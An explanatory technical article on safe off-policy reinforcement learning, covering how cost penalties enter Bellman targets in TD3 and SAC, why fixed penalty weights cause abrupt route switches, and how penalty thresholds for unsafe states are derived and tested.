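# Safety costs in the value function: how off-policy reinforcement learning trades task return against safety

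## Rewards, costs and learning from stored experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it learns to maximize its total reward. Rewards alone often leave safety out. A delivery robot rewarded only for speed will drive through a crowd if that is the quickest route. Safe reinforcement learning addresses this problem, commonly by adding a second number, the cost, for each unsafe step. The agent must then balance reward against cost, and how it does so depends on where the cost enters the learning algorithm. One natural place is the value function, the learned estimate of future reward that guides the agent's choice of action.

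### The value function and its target

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the environment is in some state s, which for a robot might be its joint angles, joint speeds and sensor readings. The agent chooses an action a, such as a torque for each motor. The environment then moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward r. The agent picks its actions using a rule called its policy, written π. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy gives each possible action a probability.

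The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Learning algorithms mostly use a discounted version of this sum, in which a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and 0.99 is a common choice. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps ahead counts for almost nothing.

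The value function Q(s, a) is the discounted return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. With an accurate Q, acting well becomes simple: in each state, prefer the action with the highest value. The agent has no such function at the start, so it has to learn one. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, describe the usual way of doing so, which rests on the Bellman equation. The value of acting now equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands. Each observed step therefore yields a number towards which to train the estimate, the Bellman target:

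y = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the policy would choose in the new state s′. Suppose the current estimate of Q(s, a) is 48, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the estimate at the next state is 50. With γ = 0.99 the target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5, and training moves the estimate of 48 part of the way towards it. Only the 1 is observed, and the rest comes from the function's own estimate at the next state. But over many updates, information about a reward spreads backwards from the states where it arises to the states that lead there, and errors in the estimates spread the same way.

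If the equation uses a cost c instead of the reward r, the same procedure yields the discounted cost that the agent should expect. Many safe reinforcement learning methods learn a reward critic Q_r and a cost critic Q_c side by side.

Robots have continuous states and actions that no table could list, so they need a value function in the form of a neural network, usually called a critic. A second network, the actor, represents the policy. Actor-critic methods train the critic to predict values and the actor to produce actions to which the critic assigns high values.

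### Replay buffers and target networks

An on-policy algorithm learns about its current policy from data that policy has just collected. Once the policy changes, the data are out of date, so the algorithm discards them and collects more. In the benchmark settings reported in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the single-agent on-policy algorithms collect 20,000 steps for each training batch.

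Off-policy learning reuses old data. The agent stores each transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. In safe reinforcement learning, the transition also includes the cost c. Old transitions remain useful for training even if the current policy would never take the same actions. The reward and next state in the Bellman target depend on the environment and the action taken, regardless of which policy chose that action. Only the next action, a′, depends on the policy, and the algorithm can recompute it from the current actor each time it samples the transition.

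Fujimoto and colleagues kept the agent's whole history in the buffer and drew 100 transitions after every time step. Over a run of a million steps, each transition was therefore used about 100 times on average.

Training towards a target that contains the network's own output is unstable, since every update to the network also shifts the target. The usual remedy is a target network, a second copy of the critic that changes slowly and supplies the Q in the target. After each update, its parameters θ′ move a small fraction τ towards the current parameters θ, so that θ′ becomes τθ + (1 − τ)θ′. At τ = 0.005, the value Fujimoto and colleagues used, the copy needs about 140 updates to close half the gap to a fixed θ. In their tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the value estimates settled at similar levels with or without a slow copy when the policy was fixed. When the policy was learning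 at the same time, fast-changing targets made the estimates diverge, because a poor critic leads the actor to make poor choices, which are then used to train the critic.

### TD3, SAC and the lower of two estimates

Most of the off-policy safe methods start from one of two algorithms, TD3 or SAC, and add a cost to it.

Fujimoto and colleagues introduced TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient). Its actor is deterministic, so during data collection the agent adds random noise to each action to try alternatives. TD3 also adds a little noise to the next action inside the Bellman target. This smooths the critic, so the actor is less likely to favour a single action that has a much higher estimated value than similar actions. Fujimoto and colleagues remark that such targets tend to produce safer policies, because they favour actions that still work when slightly perturbed. "Delayed"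 refers to the actor, which TD3 updates only once for every two updates of the critics.

SAC (soft actor-critic) has a random actor. At each step its objective adds a bonus to the reward, α times the entropy of the policy, where entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over the available actions. The factor α is the temperature. A high temperature keeps the agent trying many actions, and as α falls to zero the objective becomes the ordinary one. The Bellman target of SAC carries the bonus too:

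y = r + γ [Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

The entropy bonus aids exploration, and researchers leave it out of the return they report. Choosing its weight α, the temperature, by hand is difficult because the right value differs between tasks and changes as the policy improves. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) therefore treats entropy as a constraint and adjusts α during training. As *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) restates the rule, α falls when the policy is more random than a target level and rises when it is less random. Safe methods with a multiplier, which is a weight on cost, adjust that weight during training in the same way.

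Both algorithms train two critics and put the lower of the two estimates into the target. In TD3 the target becomes:

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

When an agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high, even if the estimation errors average zero. Suppose two actions are each worth 10, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The higher estimate is 11 in three cases out of four and 9 in the other, so it averages 10.5. The Bellman target passes this upward bias back to earlier states. The same problem arises when an actor is trained to choose actions that its critic rates highly. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates has the opposite effect. If both critics judge one action worth 10, with independent errors of the same size, the lower estimate averages 9.5.

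Fujimoto and colleagues checked that the bias occurs in practice. They trained DDPG, the algorithm TD3 builds on, on two simulated walking robots for a million steps. They then compared the average value estimate over 10,000 states with the discounted return the policy earned over 1,000 episodes, and the estimates were clearly too high. An established remedy from tasks with discrete actions, which uses the target network to evaluate the chosen action, hardly helped, because the current and target networks are nearly the same in a slowly changing actor-critic system. Training two separate critics worked better, though some overestimation remained until they also used the lower of the two critics' estimates.

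The effect of the lower-of-two rule on return varied greatly between robots. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed the rule from TD3 and left the rest in place, the average return fell from 4,185 to 850 on the four-legged Ant and from 3,305 to 1,837 on Hopper. On HalfCheetah it rose slightly, from 9,533 to 9,793. The rule therefore does not improve return on every robot, but it helps a lot where overestimation is harmful.

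The minimum of the two critics' estimates can be too low. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this because low estimates are largely harmless for rewards. The actor avoids an action that looks worse than it is, so the error does not spread far. For a cost critic, low estimates are harmful because they make dangerous actions look safe.

### When every trial may do harm

Sample efficiency is how much an algorithm learns from a given number of steps in the environment. In a simulator, it mainly affects computing time. Ji and colleagues note that most agents still train mostly or entirely in simulation, where safety is a minor concern. They expect a shift towards training in the real world because simulators reproduce some things badly, such as people working alongside a machine. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, give driving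 in mixed traffic and medical treatment advice as cases where the agent has to collect real data.

When an agent learns in the real world, every step risks injury or damage. If a half-trained driving policy has one collision in every 10,000 steps, an algorithm that needs ten million steps at that level causes a thousand collisions, and one that needs a million causes a hundred. Reusing stored data reduces the number of new steps needed, and therefore the number of collisions, which is the main reason for wanting safe off-policy methods.

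The advantage comes with two reservations. First, off-policy algorithms often begin with blind exploration. On Ant and HalfCheetah, TD3 spent its first 10,000 steps on a purely exploratory policy, which would not be allowed on a road. Second, the cost during training can differ from the cost of the learned policy, because an off-policy agent may explore with a different and riskier policy. An on-policy agent avoids this by collecting its data with the policy it is improving. Li and colleagues observe that most existing safe methods are on-policy for this kind of reason, and that off-policy ones have struggled to stay within their safety limits both in training and in use.

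### The constrained problem, and two ways to count cost

The usual formal statement of safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It extends the MDP by a cost c, which is never negative, and a cost limit d. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the task is to find the policy π that achieves:

maximum E[Q_r(s, a)] subject to E[Q_c(s, a)] ≤ d

The symbol E stands for the average over the states and actions that the policy produces. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cumulative cost is at most d. Ji and colleagues allow several costs, each with its own limit, and a policy is admissible only if it meets every limit. Because each limit applies to an expectation, a single episode may exceed it without breaking the constraint. Costs below the limit do not affect how policies are ranked, so a policy whose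 expected cost equals the limit ranks above one with zero cost if its expected return is even slightly higher.

In practice the limit d needs some care with units. Benchmarks quote it per episode, as a plain count: 25 units of cost in 1,000 steps, say. A cost critic predicts a discounted sum, which is a much smaller number. On-policy methods can avoid the problem by comparing the measured cost of recent episodes with the limit. Off-policy methods read the cost from the critic, so they have to convert the limit first. Li and colleagues use this formula for an episode of T steps:

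d = d_episode × (1 − γ^T) / (T × (1 − γ))

The formula spreads the allowance evenly over the episode and then discounts it. An allowance of 25 units over 1,000 steps is 0.025 per step. At γ = 0.99, the discount weights for 1,000 steps add up to almost exactly 100, so the discounted limit is 0.025 × 100 = 2.5. An algorithm that limited its critic's estimate to 25 instead would permit ten times too much cost. For their navigation tasks, Li and colleagues use 400-step episodes, γ = 0.975 and an episode limit of 10, which give a discounted limit of 1.0.

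The conversion assumes that costs arrive evenly, which they do not. If an agent incurs all 25 units of cost in the first 25 steps, the discounted cost from the start of the episode is about 22, compared with about 0.001 if it incurs them in the last 25 steps. Averaging the critic over all the states of the episode only partly evens this out, giving 0.3 for the early costs and 2.5, exactly the limit, for the late ones. A policy can therefore satisfy the discounted limit while breaking the episodic one, or the reverse. Reported limits are also worth checking before comparing results. For their velocity tasks, Li and colleagues state an episode limit of 5 in the body of the paper and 25 in the appendix, which would convert to 0.5 and 2.5.

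### The Safety Gymnasium tasks

Much of the experimental evidence comes from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks that Ji and colleagues built as a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym. Its navigation tasks place a robot on a plane among obstacles. The robot may be a simple Point that turns and drives, a Car with two driven wheels, or a harder-to-control robot such as the four-legged Ant. In Goal tasks it travels to a series of target positions, in Button tasks it presses whichever button lights up, and in Push tasks it moves a box to a target. These three tasks give small rewards for progress and a larger one for each success. In Circle tasks the robot earns reward by moving around a circle that extends beyond the permitted zone. Costs arise when the robot enters a hazard zone, bumps into a fragile vase or a pillar, or touches a moving object. A name such as PointGoal1 identifies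 the robot, task and difficulty level. The velocity tasks have no obstacles. A walking or running robot earns more reward the faster it moves, but receives a cost of 1 at every step on which its speed exceeds a threshold.

Ji and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 per episode throughout, which requires a much larger reduction in cost in some tasks than in others. PPO, an on-policy algorithm that ignores cost, incurred about 48 units per episode on PointGoal1, 399 on CarButton1 and 933 on the velocity version of HalfCheetah, where it broke the speed limit on nearly all 1,000 steps. The two task families also differ in how hard the cost is to learn. In a velocity task, the signal is immediate because the cost depends on the robot's current speed. In navigation, the cost stays at zero for long stretches until the robot touches a hazard, so the critic must learn from rare events which approaches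 lead to contact.

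## Subtracting a weighted cost inside the Bellman target

The simplest way to make a value function account for hazards is to charge for them in the reward. At each step the agent receives r − λc instead of r, where λ is the penalty weight, the price of one unit of cost in units of reward. A single combined critic learns the discounted sum of these net amounts, and its Bellman target is:

y = r − λc + γ Q(s′, a′)

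The designer chooses λ before training and leaves it fixed. Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023), in *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC and TD3 this way on the Safety Gym navigation tasks, giving a fixed negative reward for each cost event. However, they found that errors in the learned values often upset the balance between gains and losses.

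### One update, step by step

Each update starts from a stored transition (s, a, r, c, s′). Suppose a robot drives into a hazard zone on its way to a goal. It receives r = 0.5 for progress and c = 1 for the hazard, and the penalty weight is 2. The current actor proposes an action a′ for the new state s′, and the lower of the two target critics' estimates for that action is 20. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.5 − 2 × 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 18.3. Without the penalty, it would be 20.3.

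Each critic then takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its estimate of Q(s, a) and 18.3. If the transition ended the episode, the target is just r − λc, because there is no future value to add.

TD3 and SAC both update the actor last. TD3 calculates how the critic's value would change with a slight change in the action, and adjusts the actor so that its action moves towards higher values. SAC does much the same with a randomly drawn action and adds its entropy bonus. In both algorithms, the cost affects the actor only through the slope of the critic. If steering further left lowers the expected weighted cost by more than it lowers the expected reward, the critic's value is higher for actions further left, and the actor learns to steer that way.

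A penalty that is the same for every available action therefore doesn't affect the choice, however large it is. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) measured how much each reward term influences an agent's choices. They trained a version of SAC with a separate value estimate for each term, then calculated how much the actor's update would change without a given term. In one run of a trained two-legged robot on an obstacle course, the reward for moving forward dominated the penalty for falling almost everywhere. The penalty dominated at two points, when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it could no longer move forward.

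### How the charge reaches earlier decisions

A small example shows how penalizing a hazard affects the decisions an agent makes before reaching it. The agent stands at a junction with two routes to a goal that gives a reward of 10. On the short route, it crosses a hazard with a cost of 1 on the second step and reaches the goal on the third. The long route has no hazard but reaches the goal on the eighth step. All other rewards and costs are zero, and γ = 0.9.

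In this example, the penalty weight is 2 and every estimate starts at zero. Each round of training sets every estimate to its target, calculated from the previous round's estimates. The estimates for the short route then change as follows.

| Round | Step 1 (leaving the junction) | Step 2 (crossing the hazard) | Step 3 (reaching the goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 10 |
| 2 | −1.8 | 7 | 10 |
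| 3 | 6.3 | 7 | 10 |

After one round, only the estimate for the hazard step includes the weighted cost. After two, the estimate at the junction includes it too, discounted to 1.8. The reward is one step further away, so it reaches the junction a round later, and the short route's estimate there settles at 6.3. The long route's estimate at the junction stays at 0 until the eighth round, when it rises to its final value of 4.78. At this weight, the trained agent therefore takes the short route despite the hazard.

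A neural critic moves only part of the way toward its target at each update and trains on transitions in random order, so it needs many more updates than this. The extra updates replay stored transitions, so they don't require more contacts with the hazard.

In round 2, the short route's estimated value was too low because it included the safety cost but not yet the reward. On harder tasks, this phase can last a long time. MacGlashan and colleagues observed it with the two-legged robot, where a random policy falls far more often than it walks. Early in training, the penalty for falling dominated, and the agent tended to stand still. It made faster progress when they started with a very small penalty and raised it during training, although it eventually learned a good policy even without the increasing penalty.

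### Splitting the combined value into reward and cost

For a fixed policy π, the combined value is the value of the rewards minus λ times the value of the costs. Writing out the discounted sum from state s and action a gives:

Q_combined(s, a) = E[Σ γ^k (r_k − λc_k)] = E[Σ γ^k r_k] − λ E[Σ γ^k c_k] = Q_r(s, a) − λ Q_c(s, a)

The middle step uses only the fact that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. MacGlashan and colleagues prove the same result for any number of weighted reward terms, and treat SAC's entropy bonus as one more term. The Bellman targets split in the same way:

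r − λc + γ(Q_r − λQ_c) = (r + γQ_r) − λ(c + γQ_c)

All three functions must share the same discount factor and policy. For the policy that takes the short route, Q_r at the junction is 8.10 and Q_c is 0.90, which gives 8.10 − 2 × 0.90 = 6.3, as in the table. The combined critic outputs only the 6.3, which isn't enough to tell whether the route is safe and moderately rewarding or hazardous and very rewarding.

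The identity does not hold if one function describes the best policy for reward and the other describes the best policy for cost. In the corridor, the short route gives the highest possible discounted reward from the junction, 8.10, and the long route gives the lowest possible discounted cost, 0. Subtracting the weighted cost from the reward then gives 8.10 for any penalty weight, but no route has a reward of 8.10 without a hazard.

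This error can lead to a wrong decision. Suppose the penalty weight is 5 and the agent can leave through a side door one step before the junction, with an immediate reward of 5 and no hazard. At the junction, the short route is worth 8.10 − 4.50 = 3.60 and the long one 4.78, so walking on to the junction is worth 0.9 × 4.78 = 4.30, which is less than the side door. The separately optimised functions give walking on a value of 0.9 × 8.10 = 7.29, so an agent using them would pass the door and end up with 4.30.

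*Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the error always has this sign, because the optimal value for a weighted sum of rewards is at most the weighted sum of the separate optimal values. Each separate value is based on the best policy for its own reward, but the agent can follow only one policy. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds that the sum is exact for single-step problems, where there are no later choices on which the policies could differ. For the entropy-regularised values that SAC uses, *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018) also gives a lower bound on the optimal value for the average of two rewards, which limits how far the average of the two separate optimal functions can exceed it.

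The choice of next action a′ in each target matters in practice. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied agents that combine several learners, each estimating the value of its own reward, and take the action with the highest total value. If each learner uses Q-learning, its target uses the next action that is best for its own reward, and the agent's overall behaviour is suboptimal. If each uses Sarsa, its target uses the action the whole agent actually takes next, and the agent can reach the global optimum. An actor-critic method with separate reward and cost critics likewise keeps its two targets consistent by taking a′ from one shared actor.

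Even then, the two values describe only the current policy. An agent trained with a weight of 2 takes the short route, and the identity correctly gives that policy a value of 3.60 at a weight of 5. Retraining at the new weight would produce a policy with a value of 4.78, because the agent would change route. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that re-evaluating an old policy under new weights does not predict what a newly optimised policy will do, and list this as a limitation of their method.

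### The price at which behaviour changes

At the junction, the short route has a combined value of 8.10 − 0.90λ, and the long route has a combined value of 4.78 for every weight λ. The two are equal at λ = (8.10 − 4.78) / 0.90 ≈ 3.69.

| Penalty weight λ | Combined value, short route | Combined value, long route | Route chosen | Discounted return | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.10 | 4.78 | short | 8.10 | 0.90 |
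| 2 | 6.30 | 4.78 | short | 8.10 | 0.90 |
| 3.6 | 4.86 | 4.78 | short | 8.10 | 0.90 |
| 3.8 | 4.68 | 4.78 | long | 4.78 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.90 | 4.78 | long | 4.78 | 0 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 3.6 does not change the agent's behaviour. Raising it to just above 3.69 eliminates the cost but reduces the discounted return by 41%, and higher weights have no further effect. A cost limit can require the agent to take the short route on half of its trips, but no weight reliably produces that behaviour. At exactly 3.69, every mixture of the two routes is equally good, so the target does not determine how often the agent takes each one.

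Near the switching point, small errors in the critic can change which route the agent learns. At a weight of 3.6, the routes' values differ by only 0.08, so two training runs with slightly different estimates could settle on different routes.

The corridor offers only two routes, which makes the jump as sharp as possible. If a robot can pass a hazard at any distance, its path may shift gradually as the weight rises. Large jumps still occur in such tasks. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) tested fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50 on Ant-Circle, a circling task for the four-legged Ant. With a penalty of 1, the policies maximised reward but incurred massive costs, while with a penalty of 5 they kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward. The experiment used TRPO, an on-policy algorithm, and three weights are too few to locate a threshold. The policies trained with a penalty of 5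 may also have earned no reward because they failed to learn, as with the robot that stood still, rather than because earning none was optimal at that penalty.

Standing still can also be the correct solution to the stated problem. Without the long route, the corridor agent would choose between the short route and doing nothing, which is worth 0. At any weight above 9, the short route has a negative combined value, so the agent does best by staying where it is.

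### Why a weight does not carry over to another task

The switching point in the corridor follows from a short formula. If the goal is worth R, the hazard lies m steps before the goal on the short route, and the long route takes k extra steps, the agent changes route at:

λ = R γ^m (1 − γ^k)

In the original corridor, R = 10, m = 1 and k = 5, so the switching point is 10 × 0.9 × 0.41 ≈ 3.69. Changing one feature at a time moves this point a lot.

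| Corridor | Weight at which the agent changes route |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.69 |
| Goal worth 100 instead of 10 | 36.9 |
| Discount factor 0.99 instead of 0.9 | 0.49 |
| Detour of 1 extra step instead of 5 | 0.90 |
| Detour of 20 extra steps instead of 5 | 7.91 |
| Crossing causes a cost only one time in ten | 36.9 |

Because λ converts cost into reward, multiplying all rewards by ten makes the same penalty ten times weaker relative to them. The discount factor determines how much return the agent loses by taking longer. At γ = 0.99, five more steps hardly reduce the value of the goal, so a small penalty is enough to make the detour worthwhile. A long detour gives up more return and therefore requires a larger λ. A risk that seldom leads to harm also requires a larger λ, since the critic learns the average penalty. None of these quantities measures how bad the harm is, so a designer who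 treats λ as the seriousness of a collision will be wrong once the reward scale or the layout changes.

A large penalty can therefore give false assurance. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that an agent may still choose a collision with a penalty of 100 if other rewards are large enough, if the penalty has the wrong scale, or if the value function generalises badly to unfamiliar situations. In the corridor, a weight of 100 keeps the agent off the short route only if the goal is worth less than about 271.

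Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the best weight varies between tasks. They trained agents with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on four navigation and four velocity tasks from Safety Gymnasium. Low weights led to policies that broke the cost limit, high weights could make policies too cautious to achieve much return, and the best weight depended heavily on the task. Their agents used on-policy PPO, but the formula above is not specific to on-policy learning, so there is little reason to expect off-policy agents to avoid the problem.

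The search also takes a lot of computation. With ten random seeds per setting, the sweep took 2,000 of the study's 2,480 training runs, and the whole study used about 57,000 processor core-hours. On a physical robot, every badly chosen weight would mean another full training run, with real collisions if the weight was too low.

### When a fixed price is a good choice

People keep using the combined critic because it has practical advantages. Any off-policy algorithm runs unchanged, because it still receives one number per step. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), where training also adjusts the weight, points out that any off-the-shelf off-policy method can optimise the policy once a learned function combines reward and cost. The designer can also change λ without collecting new data. Since the buffer holds r and c separately, the designer can recompute r − λc for every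 old transition and train a new critic on the results.

One value is also easier to learn than several. When MacGlashan and colleagues simply gave SAC a separate output for each reward term, it did significantly worse than ordinary SAC across eight simulated tasks. Part of the trouble came from taking the lower of two estimates for each term separately, which made the total too low. Choosing the network with the lower total and using all of its estimates worked better. A combined critic avoids this complication. Taking the lower of two combined estimates is also cautious, because underestimating the combined value means assuming less reward or more cost than the agent can expect.

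A fixed penalty weight is easiest to justify when harm can be converted into reward at a known rate. Suppose a warehouse robot earns its operator 2 euros per parcel, and each item it breaks costs 30 euros to replace. If the reward is 1 per parcel, the right penalty weight is 15 per broken item. The sudden change of route is then not a defect, because it happens when the damage starts to cost more than the time saved is worth, apart from the distortion that discounting introduces.

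Injuries have no such price list, so designers of driving agents have tried various substitutes. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes collision penalties set by hand, some of which differ for pedestrians, vehicles and static obstacles. Other reward functions base the penalty on the damage or the car's speed at impact, which makes the number less arbitrary. If designers penalize only collisions, a near miss gets the same reward as a safe drive, so some add a penalty that grows as the time to collision shrinks.

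A weight is easier to judge in everyday units, however it was chosen. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) converts published reward functions into such units by calculating the number of kilometres per collision at which the rewards for driving balance the penalty for crashing. For one function, this was a collision every 110 metres. The calculation needs no training run, so a designer can reject such a weight before any agent learns from it.

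## Targets designed to rule out violations altogether

An agent with a fixed penalty weight will still accept a violation if the reward for it is large enough. When no reward could justify the harm, the designer needs a value function that ranks every unsafe action below every safe one. A very large penalty is the obvious way to get one, and in the corridor example every weight above 3.69 kept the agent off the hazard. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that such a threshold exists much more generally, and they work out what determines its size.

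### When a large penalty is enough

Massiani and colleagues start from a set of failure states, such as a robot lying broken on the floor. Failure is already unavoidable from some states outside this set, such as when the robot has driven off a shelf but not yet hit the floor. The states from which the agent can avoid failure forever form the viability kernel, and a policy is safe if it always keeps the agent inside it.

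The result assumes that the environment is deterministic, rewards stay within fixed bounds, and the agent starts inside the kernel. It also assumes that if the agent leaves the kernel, it fails within T_f steps whatever it does, and that it receives a penalty p once when it fails. This is equivalent to a cost of 1 with a penalty weight of p.

Under these assumptions, there is a finite penalty threshold p* above which every optimal policy for the penalised problem avoids failure and earns the highest return any safe policy can. Setting the penalty far above p* does no harm in theory, because an optimal agent never incurs it, so its size doesn't affect the values inside the kernel.

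The proof compares the values of states outside and inside the kernel. From outside, the agent can collect high rewards for at most T_f steps before it incurs the penalty p, so raising p lowers the value of all these states without limit. From inside, the agent can always stay safe and avoid the penalty, so the values have a lower bound that does not depend on p. Once p is large enough, leaving is therefore worse than staying for every state in the kernel.

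The threshold grows exponentially with the time to failure because discounting shrinks distant penalties. Massiani and colleagues calculate the threshold exactly for the robot on the shelf, using a deliberately bad reward that penalizes the robot for time on the shelf and rewards it while it falls. With their settings, the threshold is about 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit of time and about 39 if it lasts 3 units. If the fall lasts 1 unit but the agent's time horizon is five times shorter, the threshold is about 59.

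The task reward matters just as much. In a second example, a simplified satellite fails if it sinks too low or drifts out of radio range, and γ is 0.6. When Massiani and colleagues rewarded only equilibrium at the right height, any penalty above zero was enough. When they gave a reward of 1 for being near that height at any speed, the satellite could earn reward on its way to failure, and the penalty had to reach 111. When they instead subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, safe states became less rewarding and the required penalty was 136.

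All of this concerns problems in which no failure is allowed. Massiani and colleagues show that the theorem does not extend to problems with a cost limit above zero.

### Deriving the penalty for an absorbing unsafe state

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a similar threshold in a form that goes straight into the Bellman target. They treat an unsafe state as absorbing: an agent that enters it stays there and pays C at every step for ever. The discounted sum of these payments is −C/(1 − γ), so a step into an unsafe state has the target:

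y = r − γC/(1 − γ)

To find a sufficient C, let H be the largest possible number of steps between an action that makes a violation unavoidable and the violation itself. For a car approaching a pedestrian, H depends on how long the car takes to stop. In the best case, the unsafe action brings the highest reward r_max for H steps, followed by −C for ever. Its value is then at most:

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ)

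A safe action leaves the agent able to stay safe for ever. Even if it earns only the lowest reward r_min at every step, its value is at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to win if the upper limit for the unsafe action lies below this figure. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives:

r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H < r_min

Solving for C gives the condition in the paper:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

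Thomas and colleagues define H as the number of steps from the first irrecoverable state, which comes one step after the action, but in their proof they count from the action. With their definition, the exponent should be H + 1. At γ = 0.99, this correction increases the first term by about 1%, so it hardly matters in practice.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the condition gives these values.

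| Steps to violation, H | C must exceed | Value of an unsafe state | Gap between that value and the best possible one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | −10.6 | 111 |
| 100 | 1.7 | −173 | 273 |
| 500 | 151 | −15,120 | 15,220 |

Massiani and colleagues' formula nearly agrees with the first row. For a violation ten steps after the action, it requires a single penalty of 11.6 instead of 10.6, because they allow the agent one more reward at the moment of failure.

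H is measured in decisions rather than seconds. If a vehicle needs five seconds to stop, H is about 50 at ten decisions per second and about 500 at a hundred. With γ unchanged, the faster controller needs a far larger penalty for the same physical danger.

Designers seldom know H or the exact range of rewards. *ROSARL* (2023) therefore has the agent estimate the penalty during training and use the latest estimate as its reward whenever it reaches an unsafe state.

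The derivation also assumes a deterministic environment. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random environments, in which an action counts as safe if the agent can keep the probability of a violation below some level p. Any other action must lead to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula for C divides by qγ^H − p. They also note that q cannot exceed p, which makes this divisor negative and reverses the inequality, so no positive penalty satisfies it when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Correcting the algebra would not solve the problem, because an action with a risk just below p and another with a risk just above it have almost the same expected penalty, so a small difference in reward can determine which one the agent prefers.

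The extension does work if safe actions are clearly less risky than all others. For example, if safe actions have a risk below 1% and all others lead to a violation within ten steps at least half the time, the formula requires a C of about 1.24, compared with 0.11 in the deterministic case.

### Tests on four simulated robots

Thomas and colleagues built their penalty into SMBPO (Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization), an extension of SAC that also learns a model of the environment, using a group of neural networks to predict the next state and reward. The algorithm simulates ten steps ahead from stored states. The critic and actor then train on batches of 10% real and 90% simulated transitions, so the agent can learn about many dangers without encountering them in the real environment. After every episode, the algorithm recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards so far.

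To guarantee safety with an imperfect model, Thomas and colleagues assume that the model's set of predictions always includes the true next state, and they build the target from the worst prediction in the set. In their experiments, they used a less strict target, the average over the networks, because it worked better. They suspect that the worst case was too conservative and hindered exploration.

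Thomas and colleagues ran SMBPO on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, with γ = 0.99, H = 10 and five random seeds. An episode ended at the first violation, which meant falling over or, for HalfCheetah, touching the ground with the head. For Hopper, Ant and Humanoid, they removed the usual bonus for staying upright because it would have built safety into the reward. They compared SMBPO with four model-free safe RL methods and with MBPO, which is the same algorithm with C = 0.

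SMBPO achieved returns similar to or higher than those of the four safe methods, with a fraction of their violations. Thomas and colleagues published these results only as curves, so the size of the reduction is hard to state exactly. Part of the advantage may come from SMBPO's learned model, but MBPO has the same model and had more violations, which suggests that the penalty also reduced violations. A single run took up to 72 hours on one graphics processor.

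In a further test, C was set by hand. Larger values led to substantially fewer violations, but the agent took longer to learn to earn reward. According to the theory, every C above the threshold gives the same optimal policies, so increasing it further can only affect how the agent learns them.

### Ending the episode at a violation

A simpler target leaves out all reward after a violation. If a violation ends the episode, the Bellman target changes from r + γQ(s′, a′) to r. An agent that could have expected a further 40 units of discounted reward loses all of them.

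*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) turns this common trick into a general method. It converts a constrained problem into an ordinary MDP by sending the agent to a final state, with a termination reward r_e, as soon as it breaks the constraint. The paper proves that, in deterministic environments, the new problem has the same optimal policy as the constrained one if r_e is low enough.

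Suppose an unsafe action gives a reward of 1 per step for ten steps before the episode ends, while the safe alternative gives 0.05 per step forever. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is about 9.6 for the unsafe action and 5 for the safe one, so without a negative termination reward the agent chooses the violation. The problem is worse in tasks that penalize the agent at every step until it reaches a goal, because ending the episode early avoids the remaining penalties.

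Early termination can save a lot of training because the agent does not have to learn how to behave after a violation, a situation a good policy never reaches. Sun and colleagues analyse finite, deterministic problems in which the agent cannot leave the unsafe states once it enters them. They compare the most reward an agent can lose during learning, relative to the best policy, with and without early termination. If 500 of 1,000 states are unsafe, their bound implies that an agent learning without termination can lose about twice as much.

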